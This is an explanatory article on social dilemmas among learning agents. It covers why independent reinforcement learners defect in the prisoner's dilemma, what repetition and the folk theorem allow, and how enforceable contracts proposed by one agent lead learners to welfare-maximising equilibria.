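# Social dilemmas among learning agents, and whether enforceable contracts resolve them

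## Background: the prisoner's dilemma, learning agents and contracts

A social dilemma is a situation where each participant gains by acting selfishly, but all would do better if everyone cooperated. Trade wars and overfishing are familiar examples. Economists and mathematicians have studied these dilemmas since about 1950, mostly among people, firms and states. Computer scientists later found the same problem in software agents that learn by trial and error. When each agent learns to raise its own reward, the agents often settle on behaviour that leaves all of them worse off.

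This raises three questions. The first is why learning agents end up there. The second is what changes if they can sign enforceable contracts, which are agreed rules that move reward from one agent to another according to what each does. The third is how the answer depends on power, meaning whether one agent earns more, has less to lose if the talks fail, or holds the right to make the offer.

### The prisoner's dilemma

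The standard example of a social dilemma is a story about two bank robbers. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), they are held in separate cells and a prosecutor makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Each robber is better off confessing, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both confess than if they both stay silent. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working at the RAND Corporation, devised the underlying game in 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the prison story to explain the game to an audience of psychologists.

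Staying silent counts as cooperating (C) and confessing as defecting (D). *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), a paper on contracts between learning agents, uses the payoffs below. You can read them as years in prison with a minus sign in front. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who picks the row.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
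| **Row cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Row defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

The four payoffs have conventional names:

- $T$, the temptation, goes to a player who defects against a cooperator. Here $T = 0$.
- $R$, the reward for mutual cooperation, is −1.
- $P$, the punishment for mutual defection, is −2.
- $S$, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who cooperates with a defector. Here $S = -3$.

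A two-player game with two actions is a prisoner's dilemma when $T > R > P > S$. This ordering makes defection the dominant action, meaning that it gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. If Column cooperates, Row gets $T = 0$ by defecting and $R = -1$ by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets $P = -2$ by defecting and $S = -3$ by cooperating. With these numbers, defecting always raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2.

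The argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs. A player doesn't have to predict the other player, trust it, or even believe it to be rational.

### Equilibrium, Pareto improvement and welfare

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Checking all four cells shows that mutual defection is the only one in this game. At (C,C), either player gains by switching to defection, from −1 to 0. At (C,D), Row gains by defecting, from −3 to −2, and at (D,C) Column gains the same amount by defecting. At (D,D), a player who switches alone falls from −2 to −3.

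A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off. Moving from (D,D) to (C,C) is one, since both players' payoffs rise from −2 to −1. Self-interested players end up at (D,D), yet it is the only outcome that both would agree to leave, because no other cell allows a Pareto improvement. From (C,C), for example, one player's payoff can rise to 0 only if the other's falls to −3.

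Welfare is the sum of the players' rewards, which is −2 under mutual cooperation, −3 when exactly one player defects, and −4 under mutual defection. It measures only the total, not how the total is divided. Welfare is higher at (D,C) than at (D,D), but Column would serve three years instead of two and so has no reason to accept the change. Once agents can bargain, the size of the total and its division are separate matters, because a contract can do well on one and badly on the other.

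Games with several stages require one more concept, because a Nash equilibrium in such a game can depend on a threat that a player would not carry out. Suppose that before play, Row may offer Column a binding agreement that both will cooperate, and Column may accept or refuse. Column announces that it will refuse any offer. If Row believes this, it gains nothing by making the offer, and both players defect. Neither can do better by changing only its own plan, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if Row did make the offer, Column would get −1 by accepting and −2 by refusing, so it would not carry out its threat.

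A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by deviating at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches. In the example, Column accepts, Row foresees this and makes the offer, and both get −1. In the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 Nobel prize in economics, Karl-Göran Mäler credited the idea of ruling out empty threats to Reinhard Selten, one of the winners. Without the offer stage, there are no threats to rule out, and mutual defection is both the Nash equilibrium and the subgame-perfect equilibrium.

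### Greed and fear

The prisoner's dilemma is the harshest member of a small family. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count a two-player game with two actions as a social dilemma when its payoffs meet these conditions:

- $R > P$: mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection.
- $R > S$: mutual cooperation is better than cooperating with a defector.
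- $2R > T + S$: mutual cooperation yields more welfare than one player exploiting the other.
- $T > R$, or $P > S$, or both.

When $T > R$, a player has a motive called greed, because it does better by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating with it. When $P > S$, it has a motive called fear, because it does better against a defector by defecting than by being exploited. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) measures the two motives by the differences $T - R$ and $P - S$, which both equal 1 in the matrix above. Two other well-known games each have only one of these motives, and their payoffs in this table come from Leibo and colleagues.

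| Game | T | R | P | S | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | 1 | 1 | both defect |
| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | one defects, the other cooperates |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | both cooperate; both defect |

In Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together or each gather plants alone. *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024) adds to the usual story by having the stag maul anyone who hunts it alone. Nobody gains by abandoning a partner who hunts, so the only reason to defect is doubt that the partner will hunt. In Chicken, the worst outcome is mutual defection, as when two drivers race towards each other and neither swerves. A player who is sure that the other will defect should give way, so players defect in the hope that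 the other will give way first.

Let $p$ be one player's estimate of the probability that the other will cooperate. In Stag Hunt, the expected payoff is $4p$ for cooperating and $2p + 1$ for defecting, so a player should cooperate when $p$ is above one half. In Chicken, a player should cooperate when $p$ is below one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoff is $2p - 3$ for cooperating and $2p - 2$ for defecting, so defecting is better by 1 at every value of $p$.

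Reassurance can therefore rescue a Stag Hunt, but it does nothing for a prisoner's dilemma, where a player who knows for certain that the other will cooperate still gains by defecting. If the players' preferences stay as they are, a remedy has to change the payoffs, or else attach later consequences to the present choice. (The payoffs may also differ between the players. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, state the same conditions for each player separately.)

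### Agents that learn

An equilibrium is an outcome that would last if the players reached it. Whether they reach it depends on how they choose their actions, and a learning agent does not start by looking at a payoff matrix and may never see one.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment over many steps. At each step it observes the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each state. The agent isn't told which action is right, so it tries different actions and shifts its policy towards those that bring more reward in the long run, including some that reduce reward slightly now but increase it later. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. A reward $t$ steps ahead has the weight $\gamma^t$, so a reward of 1 at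 every step forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20 if $\gamma = 0.95$ and 2 if $\gamma = 0.5$. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that $1 - \gamma$ can equivalently be read as the probability that the process ends after any given step, so an agent with a low discount factor acts as if the process will probably end soon.

The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning rests on the assumption that the environment contains no other agents that adapt. Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, proposed in 1994 to replace it with a model that Lloyd Shapley had introduced in 1953. A Markov game has a set of states and, for each agent, a set of actions and a reward function. At every step all agents act at once. Their joint actions, together with the current state, decide what reward each agent gets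 and how likely each possible next state is. If $\pi$ stands for the policies of all the agents, the payoff of agent $i$ from a starting state $s_0$ is its expected discounted reward:

$$V_i^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,R_i(s_0, \mathbf{a}_0) + \gamma\, R_i(s_1, \mathbf{a}_1) + \gamma^2 R_i(s_2, \mathbf{a}_2) + \cdots\,\big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, and $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the list of all agents' actions at that step. Welfare is now the sum of $V_i^{\pi}(s_0)$ over the agents. The policies form a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its own $V_i^{\pi}(s_0)$ by changing only its own policy. They form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the same holds from every state $s$. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma is the special case with a single state and a single step.

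A Markov game usually has no action labelled "defect". In Cleanup, one of the games that Christoffersen and colleagues study, agents earn reward by eating apples. The apples grow only if somebody clears pollution from a nearby river, and clearing it earns nothing. An agent that never goes near the river is defecting, but one has to watch it for a while to know. Leibo and colleagues therefore treat cooperation and defection as properties of whole policies. They choose a set of cooperative policies and a set of defecting ones, play out every pairing within and across the sets, and use the long-run payoffs as $R$, $S$, $T$ and $P$. If these payoffs meet the conditions listed above, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

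An acknowledged weakness of the method is that cooperativeness comes in degrees, so the researcher has to set thresholds on some measure, such as how often an agent attacks its rivals. Some policies will fall into neither set. The resulting matrix describes the chosen policies, so different thresholds might give a different matrix.

The agents in Leibo and colleagues' experiments are independent learners. Each adjusts its behaviour to raise its own reward and treats the others as part of a changing environment. The researchers call this a form of bounded rationality, since no agent reasons about how the others are learning.

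### Cooperation with and without an enforcer

Dilemmas of this kind are common, and even a simple trade can be one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bill, who has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, and Rose, who has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Both would most like to have two caps. If each decides separately whether to hand over a cap, each does better by keeping it whatever the other does, so they never swap. People do trade in practice, sometimes because they expect to deal with each other again and sometimes because a court or a marketplace enforces the deal.

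According to Econlib's biography of Nash, he distinguished games in which players can make enforceable agreements from games in which they cannot, where any cooperation has to be self-enforcing. *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) analyzes the second case. No outsider judges whether a party has broken the agreement, assesses the damage or imposes a penalty. Each party keeps to the agreement until the immediate gain from stopping exceeds the present value of what it expects from continuing.

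With the payoffs above, a player who abandons mutual cooperation gains 1 immediately but loses 1 in every later round if the other player responds by defecting permanently. This deters defection only if the game lasts long enough, and the player values future payoffs enough, for the later losses to outweigh the immediate gain. Nash noted early on, in comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment, that when the game has no fixed end, cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever can be an equilibrium.

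An agreement is enforceable, by contrast, if its terms take effect whether or not the party that owes still wants to comply. Such an agreement can support cooperation even if the players never meet again. A promise alone is not enough, because it leaves the payoffs unchanged. But if a player who defects is certain to have to pay the other a penalty of more than 1, cooperation becomes the dominant action.

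Researchers use the word "contract" for both enforced and unenforced agreements between artificial agents. Christoffersen and colleagues build enforcement into the game, so that once the agents have signed, the environment changes their rewards. An agent may still defect and accept the penalty, but it cannot break the contract. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, study language-model agents that negotiate supply agreements in ordinary English, which nothing then enforces. They observe that keeping such an agreement may not be in a party's own interest unless there is repetition, reputation or a third party to enforce it. Results about enforced contracts therefore do not show whether agents will honour a contract that they are free to ignore.

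*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four of these remedies on the same games. Two of them, repeated play with one partner and a visible record of past conduct towards other partners, are self-enforcing. The other two rely on something outside the players, either a mediator to whom they can delegate the decision or a contract with payments attached. None of the four creates any additional reward. The paper proves that under each of them, if all players prefer some outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, a subgame-perfect equilibrium exists that gives them the payoffs of that outcome. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma therefore becomes possible, but not inevitable. No matter how long two players expect to keep meeting, defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, and agents that learn by trial and error may well find that one first.

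## Theory: why independent learners defect, and what repetition can do

### The pull towards defection

Suppose that Row cooperates with probability $p$ and Column with probability $q$ in the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section. Weighting each payoff by the probability of its cell gives Row's expected payoff:

$$V_1 = -pq - 3p(1-q) + 0\cdot(1-p)q - 2(1-p)(1-q) = -2 - p + 2q$$

Many learning algorithms use some form of gradient ascent, in which the agent shifts its policy slightly at each update in the direction that raises its expected payoff fastest. The slope of $V_1$ in $p$ is −1 whatever $p$ and $q$ are, so Row lowers $p$ at every update until it reaches 0. The game is symmetric, so Column does the same with $q$. If both start by cooperating 90% of the time and the step size is 0.01, both always defect after 90 updates. Each agent's expected payoff falls from −1.1 to −2, even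 though each of its updates would have raised that payoff if the other agent's policy had stayed fixed.

In other prisoner's dilemmas the slope may vary, but it is always negative, because it equals $-[q(T-R) + (1-q)(P-S)]$, minus a weighted average of greed and fear, which are both positive. *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2013) proves a broader result for two gradient learners with very small steps in any game with two players and two actions. Either their policies converge to a Nash equilibrium, or their average payoffs converge to those of one. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so the starting point does not affect the outcome.

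Welfare falls because of the term $2q$. When Row lowers $p$ by 0.1, it gains 0.1 and Column loses 0.2. When both agents do this, each gains 0.1 from its own change and loses 0.2 from the other's. Row's gradient leaves out this loss because it is computed with $q$ held fixed, as part of the environment. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) points out that this is correct when the other agents' policies are frozen, but wrong when all the agents are changing at once during training.

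In the one-shot game, correcting this mistake wouldn't help. Column's slope is also −1 whatever Row does, so Row has no way to influence what Column learns. The mistake starts to matter when agents can react to each other's past actions, because Row's conduct then affects whether cooperation pays for Column. An independent learner still ignores this influence. (Some later algorithms do model the other agent's learning.)

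Algorithms with a "no-regret" guarantee are also judged without considering how the other player would have responded to different actions. Over many rounds, such an algorithm earns on average about as much as the best single action would have earned against the same moves by the other player. Since cooperating always earns 1 less than defecting against the same move in this game, an agent can meet this guarantee only by almost never cooperating. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes families of algorithms that provably reach the equilibrium of the one-shot game, even though repeated play has other equilibria that sustain cooperation.

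### What repetition makes possible

Now let the two players meet again and again, with discount factor $\gamma$. Suppose each follows Nash's strategy of defecting forever once somebody has defected, which is known as grim trigger. A player who keeps cooperating gets $R$ in every round. A player who defects gets $T$ once and $P$ in every round after that. Cooperating is at least as good when

$$\frac{R}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; T + \frac{\gamma P}{1-\gamma}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \gamma \;\ge\; \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

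With the background payoffs, the threshold is $(0+1)/(0+2) = 1/2$. At $\gamma = 0.95$, permanent cooperation yields −20 and a defection followed by punishment yields −38. At $\gamma = 0.4$ the figures are about −1.67 and −1.33, so defecting is better. The threat is also credible, because once the punishment has started, the other player will defect in every round and the best reply is to defect as well. Grim trigger is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium at or above the threshold.

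If $\gamma$ is the probability of another round, $\gamma = 1/2$ means the game lasts two rounds on average. That is not much repetition, but the players must not know which round is the last, a condition Tewolde and colleagues call crucial. If both know that round 100 is the last, neither can punish a defection in that round, so both defect. Cooperation in round 99 then earns no reward in round 100, so both defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

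### The folk theorem and what it leaves open

Mutual cooperation is only one of the outcomes that patient players can sustain. According to the folk theorem, if the players are patient enough, some equilibrium supports any pair of average payoffs per round that meets two conditions. The pair must be feasible, meaning that some mixture of the four cells produces it, and it must give each player more than that player can secure alone. In this game that amount is −2, the least a player who always defects can get. Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, state a version for agents that remember only a limited number of recent rounds, in which the payoffs of subgame-perfect equilibria can come arbitrarily close to any such pair.

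Many of these equilibria favor one player. Suppose Column always cooperates, while Row repeats a cycle of cooperating for two rounds and defecting in the third. Row averages −2/3 per round and Column −5/3. If any departure from the pattern triggers permanent defection, Column does best to keep cooperating, because −5/3 is better than the −2 per round it would get under permanent defection. With these payoffs, the pattern is an equilibrium when $\gamma$ is above about 0.83, so it requires more patient players than equal cooperation does. The same pattern with the roles reversed is also an equilibrium.

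Permanent mutual defection is still an equilibrium, however patient the players are. The folk theorem shows that patient players can sustain cooperation, but it doesn't predict which equilibrium they will reach or how they will divide the gains.

### Memory, exploration and starting values

Researchers have tested learners on this problem for three decades. In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) studied agents that used Q-learning. Most reinforcement learning research at the time dealt with single agents or with agents whose interests coincided. A Q-learning agent keeps a table of estimates, called Q-values, for each action in each state. A Q-value is the discounted reward the agent expects if it takes that action now and acts as well as it can afterwards. The agent usually picks the action with the highest Q-value, but sometimes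 explores by trying another. Sandholm and Crites varied the exploration schedule and the way the agents stored their Q-values. Tewolde and colleagues cite the work as evidence that independent learning tends towards defection.

Memory is the first requirement for anything better. An agent that cannot condition its action on what happened before cannot punish or reward, so however often it plays, it faces the one-shot problem. If it remembers the last round, it has four states to distinguish and $2^4 = 16$ deterministic strategies. According to Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, only three of these can be stable when both players use the same one:

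| Last round (own action, other's action) | Always defect | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | D | C | C |
| C, D | D | D | D |
| D, C | D | D | D |
| D, D | D | D | C |

Independent learners can still defect when they have memory and patience. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, gave two independent gradient learners the background payoffs, a memory of one round and a discount factor of 0.96, far above the threshold of 1/2. Over 50 training runs, the agents averaged −1.98 per round, almost exactly the payoff of permanent mutual defection.

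*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) gives a formula that helps explain why independent learners defect. Let $r$ be the partner's reciprocity, meaning how much more likely the partner is to cooperate after the learner cooperates than after the learner defects. In a long game, one extra unit of cooperation lowers the learner's payoff by 1 directly and raises it by $2r$ through the partner's response, since each act of cooperation by the partner is worth 2. The gradient therefore favours cooperation only if $r$ exceeds 1/2. If the partner's two probabilities of cooperating start at random values between 0 and 1, there is a one in eight chance that $r$ is this high. Otherwise, the learner becomes less cooperative, whatever its partner did last.

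Exploration causes a different problem, because an exploratory defection looks like a real one. Take two grim-trigger players with a one-round memory who each make the wrong move 5% of the time. When both are cooperating, the chance that at least one of them slips in the next round is almost 10%. They then both defect until they happen to cooperate by mistake in the same round, which has a 1 in 400 chance of happening each round. In the long run, both cooperate in only 2.5% of rounds.

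Win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, recovers from mistakes much better. After a single slip, both players defect once and then return to cooperation. But such a short punishment deters less. A defector gains $T - R$ immediately and loses only $R - P$ in the next round, so the strategy can be an equilibrium only if $\gamma$ is at least $(T-R)/(R-P)$. With the background payoffs this ratio is 1, so the strategy is not an equilibrium for any discount factor below 1. The background game does have a cooperative equilibrium, but mistakes soon end the cooperation.

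In games with a weaker temptation, learners can move from defection to cooperation. Bertrand and colleagues proved this for Q-learners that start by always defecting, if their initial estimates for cooperating are too high. Each round of mutual defection lowers the estimate for defecting towards its true value, $P/(1-\gamma)$. When it drops below the inflated estimate for cooperating, both agents switch to cooperating. For a time they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, because their estimate for defecting after a cooperative round is still higher than their estimate for cooperating. That estimate for defecting then falls too, and the agents settle on win-stay, lose-shift.

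The proof assumes that the initial estimates lie within a certain range. In the researchers' tests, agents did not reach win-stay, lose-shift when any one of the conditions on these estimates was violated. The proof also assumes small learning steps and a small exploration rate. In the researchers' simulations, cooperation disappeared at an exploration rate of 0.2. Finally, the discount factor must exceed $(T-R)/(R-P)$, so the theorem does not cover the background game.

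The most important assumption is self-play, which here means that both agents act from one shared table. They therefore switch to cooperation in the same round, and neither has to cooperate first and be exploited. Two separate learners have no such protection. Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that their proof needs this assumption, though they cite simulations in which separate learners also cooperated most of the time. (When the learners are sellers setting prices, this kind of cooperation harms their customers.)

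### Which outcome learners reach

Askenazi-Golan and colleagues dropped the shared table and proved that separate learners, whether Q-learners or gradient learners, will with high probability settle at almost any outcome the folk theorem allows, if they start near enough to a suitable equilibrium. Permanent defection attracts nearby learners in the same way. The outcome depends on the size of each equilibrium's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which learners end up there. The proof does not establish how large these basins are.

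*Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) later derived bounds on two of these basins for a variant of Q-learning in which agents move only part of the way towards each newly learned policy. It also identified the conditions under which grim trigger and permanent defection are both equilibria of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Step size does not change which equilibria exist, but it changes how often learners reach each one. Smaller steps favour the equilibrium in which the best action beats the alternative by a wider margin. That may be either grim trigger or permanent defection, so smaller steps do not always favour cooperation.

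*Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) models a population in which strategies spread in proportion to their success. Below a critical discount factor, every starting mix of strategies ends in defection. Adding more strategies shrinks the set of starting mixes that lead to pure defection, and in the limit that set vanishes. This result is more hopeful than that of Foerster and colleagues' experiment, but it concerns a population that already contains some players of every strategy, whereas a pair of learners has to discover reciprocity for itself.

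Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations also suggest that a population has advantages over a pair. In the simulations, 2,500 gradient learners played one another with the same ratio of cost to benefit as in the background game. When all had the same learning rate, they ended in permanent defection. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, the population moved towards generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that almost always returns cooperation and, with these payoffs, forgives about half of all defections. The population's payoffs were close to those of full cooperation.

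Forgiveness collapsed early whether learning rates were equal or varied. With varied rates, some slow learners still had high reciprocity when this happened, which made it worthwhile for others to cooperate again. In 500 simulations, the researchers pushed part of the population away from generous tit-for-tat. The population always recovered if learning rates varied and never did if they were equal. Small random errors in learning had a similar benefit in a population with equal rates, but two noisy learners on their own still ended in mutual defection.

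These results all describe where learning ends up. Agents that never stop exploring may not settle anywhere, so Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, asked how much of the time such agents cooperate. They studied independent Q-learners with a one-round memory and constant learning and exploration rates. The agents kept moving between strategies. Win-stay, lose-shift was the cooperative equilibrium that mattered, and grim trigger hardly ever appeared.

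Meylahn and Schäfer reasoned that agents leave an equilibrium when random fluctuations reverse the order of two Q-values, so an equilibrium lasts longer when its smallest gap between Q-values is larger. They compared these gaps for win-stay, lose-shift and for permanent defection to derive a heuristic formula for the discount factor above which cooperation should dominate. In simulations of 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, the formula scored between 0.85 and 0.95 on a measure where always guessing the same outcome earns at most 0.5.

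When exploration is very rare, the formula requires $R - P$ to be more than half of $T - S$, and more exploration makes the requirement stricter. In the background game $R - P$ is a third of $T - S$, so the discount factor would have to be at least 2, but it cannot exceed 1. Two such learners should therefore spend most of their time defecting, however patient they are.

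## Theory: what a contract achieves when one agent proposes it

### A payment of 1.5 for defecting

An enforceable contract can lead the same learners to cooperate, even if they have no memory and play only once. Suppose that before a single round of the background game, Row and Column sign a contract under which whoever defects pays the other 1.5. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell use this example in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), another version of *Get It in Writing*. The payoffs become:

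| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **Row defects** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

If only Row defects, Row gets 0 from the game and pays 1.5, while Column gets −3 and receives 1.5. If both defect, the two payments cancel. The payments don't change welfare in any cell, but each player now gets 0.5 more by cooperating than by defecting, whatever the other player does.

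Any payment above 1 would make cooperation dominant, but a payment of 1.5 also gives each player exactly half the welfare in every cell, so their interests coincide. If Row cooperates with probability $p$ and Column with probability $q$, Row's expected payoff is

$$V_1 = -2 - p + 2q + 1.5(p - q) = -2 + 0.5p + 0.5q$$

The contract changes the slope in $p$ from −1 to +0.5. With a step size of 0.01, two gradient learners that start by cooperating 90% of the time therefore always cooperate after 20 updates, whereas without the contract they always defect after 90 updates.

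Both players also have a reason to sign. Each gets −1 if both sign, but if either refuses, they play the original game, both defect, and each gets −2. They don't have to trust each other, and neither ever has to pay once they have signed.

### The general contract and the game around it

In a Markov game with $n$ agents, a contract specifies a transfer $\theta_i(s, \mathbf{a})$ for each agent $i$, which depends on the state $s$ and the joint action $\mathbf{a}$. A positive number means that the agent receives reward and a negative number means that it pays. The contract may also include a signing payment $\tau_i$, which takes effect once, when the agents sign. Both kinds of transfer must sum to zero:

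$$\sum_{i} \theta_i(s, \mathbf{a}) = 0 \ \text{ for every } s \text{ and } \mathbf{a}, \qquad \sum_{i} \tau_i = 0$$

While the contract is in force, agent $i$ still maximises its own reward, but that reward is $R_i(s, \mathbf{a}) + \theta_i(s, \mathbf{a})$ at each step instead of $R_i(s, \mathbf{a})$. In the example, Row's transfer is −1.5 when only Row defects, +1.5 when only Column defects and 0 otherwise, and there is no signing payment. Christoffersen's 2024 thesis, *Mitigating Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Formal Contracting*, describes such a contract as a binding modification of all the agents' objective functions.

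The contract stage and the original game together make up a larger game, the augmented game:

1. One agent, the proposer, picks a contract from the contract space, which is the set of contracts that the rules allow. One option is an empty contract with no transfers.
2. The other agents accept or refuse, one after another.
3. If all accept, the signing payments take effect and the agents play the original game with the modified rewards. If any agent refuses, they play it with the original rewards.

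Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the agents fully observe the game and the contract space is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the augmented game maximises welfare. This rules out the bad equilibria that may remain under Tewolde and colleagues' result from the background section, which guarantees only that a good equilibrium exists.

### Why every equilibrium maximises welfare

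Let agent 1 be the proposer. Let $W^*$ be the highest welfare any joint policy can achieve, and let $d_i$ be agent $i$'s fallback payoff, which it gets if any agent refuses the contract. Policies depend only on the current state, so the fallback payoffs are the same whichever contract an agent has refused.

The proof begins with an upper limit on what the proposer can get. Every other agent can refuse, so in equilibrium it ends up with at least $d_i$. Contracts only move reward around, so the payoffs of all the agents add up to at most $W^*$. The proposer's payoff therefore cannot exceed

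$$W^* - \sum_{i \ge 2} d_i$$

In the prisoner's dilemma with Row as proposer, this limit is $-2 - (-2) = 0$.

A contract can make the agents do what is best for the group. A planner who controlled every agent's action and wanted to maximise welfare would face an ordinary single-agent problem, so there is an optimal policy $\pi^*$ that assigns one action to each agent in each state. Under the contract, an agent that takes any other action pays a penalty $K$, which the other agents receive in equal shares.

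The penalty $K$ has to outweigh anything that an agent could gain by deviating, now or later. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the highest and lowest reward that any agent can get in one step. An agent that always complies never incurs the penalty, so it gets at least the lowest reward at every step. This gives a lower bound on every agent's future payoff. Each agent's payoff also has an upper bound, because the total is limited and the others must get at least their lower bounds. The two bounds differ by $n\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, so one deviation cannot gain an agent more than that. If $K$ is larger, complying is strictly better in every state, and $\pi^*$ is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium under the contract.

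Some agents may do badly under $\pi^*$, such as one that spends its time clearing the river in Cleanup while the others eat apples. The signing payment compensates them. For each agent other than the proposer, set

$$\tau_i = d_i + \varepsilon - V_i^{\pi^*}(s_0)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Each of these agents then gets $d_i + \varepsilon$ by signing and $d_i$ by refusing. The last one to answer accepts, and those before it foresee this and accept too. The proposer gets the rest, which falls short of its upper limit by only $(n-1)\varepsilon$.

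The proposer must receive the upper limit in any equilibrium, because otherwise it could do better by offering a contract of this kind with a small enough $\varepsilon$. It can reach the limit only if welfare equals $W^*$ and every other agent gets exactly its fallback payoff. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium therefore maximises welfare, although the proposer takes the whole surplus.

Agents that get exactly their fallback payoffs are indifferent between accepting and refusing. If they refused, even some of the time, when there was a surplus to lose, the proposer would prefer to add a small $\varepsilon$ to their payoffs so that they strictly preferred to accept. But half that amount would also be enough, so the proposer would have no best offer. In equilibrium, then, indifferent agents must accept the proposer's contract when there is a surplus. If there is no surplus, refusing does no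 harm, because the agents already maximise welfare without a contract.

### Answers in turn and memory

With three or more agents, it matters that those responding to the proposal answer in turn. If two of them answer at the same time and each expects the other to refuse, neither loses anything by refusing, so they can reject a contract that would benefit both. With only two agents, one proposes and the other's answer decides the outcome.

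The proof also assumes that agents do not base their later play on which offer somebody refused. As the previous section showed, two very patient players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can use their memory of past play to sustain a pattern in which Row averages −2/3 per round and Column −5/3, or the same pattern with the roles reversed. Suppose they play the first pattern if Row offers nothing and the second if Column refuses an offer. Column will then refuse any contract that gives it less than −2/3. Full cooperation yields only −2 in total, so Row can get at most −4/3 from a contract that Column accepts. Row gets −2/3 by offering nothing, so it makes no offer, and total welfare stays at −7/3 per round instead of rising to −2.

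### What the enforcer can observe

The proof needs less than full observation. A contract has to penalise each agent for departing from the agreed policy, so the enforcer must be able to detect departures and tell who is responsible.

Suppose the enforcer in the prisoner's dilemma sees only the sum of the two rewards. If one player defects, the sum is −3 whoever it is, so the transfer must be the same in both cases. Let Column pay Row $t$ when the sum is −2 and $u$ when it is −3. Row keeps cooperating only if $-1 + t \ge 0 + u$, and Column only if $-1 - t \ge 0 - u$. Adding the two conditions gives $-2 \ge 0$, which is false, so no payment of any size can deter both players. An enforcer that could destroy reward could fine both players, but a contract can only move reward between them.

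A single agent working for an employer is an easier case, because it is clear who is responsible. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that the employer gains nothing by monitoring such an agent's actions if the agent is risk neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average payoff. The agent can pay the employer a fixed fee and keep whatever it produces, so any output lost to slacking reduces only the agent's own payoff. Standard reinforcement learners are risk neutral, but this solution does not work for a group whose members can all blame one another.

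Noisy observation is less of a problem than not knowing who defected. If the enforcer misreads each action with probability $e$, a cooperator pays $x$ with probability $e$ and a defector pays it with probability $1-e$, so a defector pays $(1-2e)x$ more on average. Cooperation is dominant if this difference exceeds 1. A payment of 1.5 is enough if the enforcer misreads fewer than one action in six. If it misreads 40% of actions, the payment must exceed 5. Larger transfers can therefore make up for poor observation, if the agents can pay them and do not mind the risk.

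### When the best contract is not available

Real contract spaces are limited, because some terms are too complicated to write down or impossible to check. The journal version of the work, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), extends the theory to limited contract spaces and shows that richer spaces lead to higher welfare, even when agents observe only part of the state.

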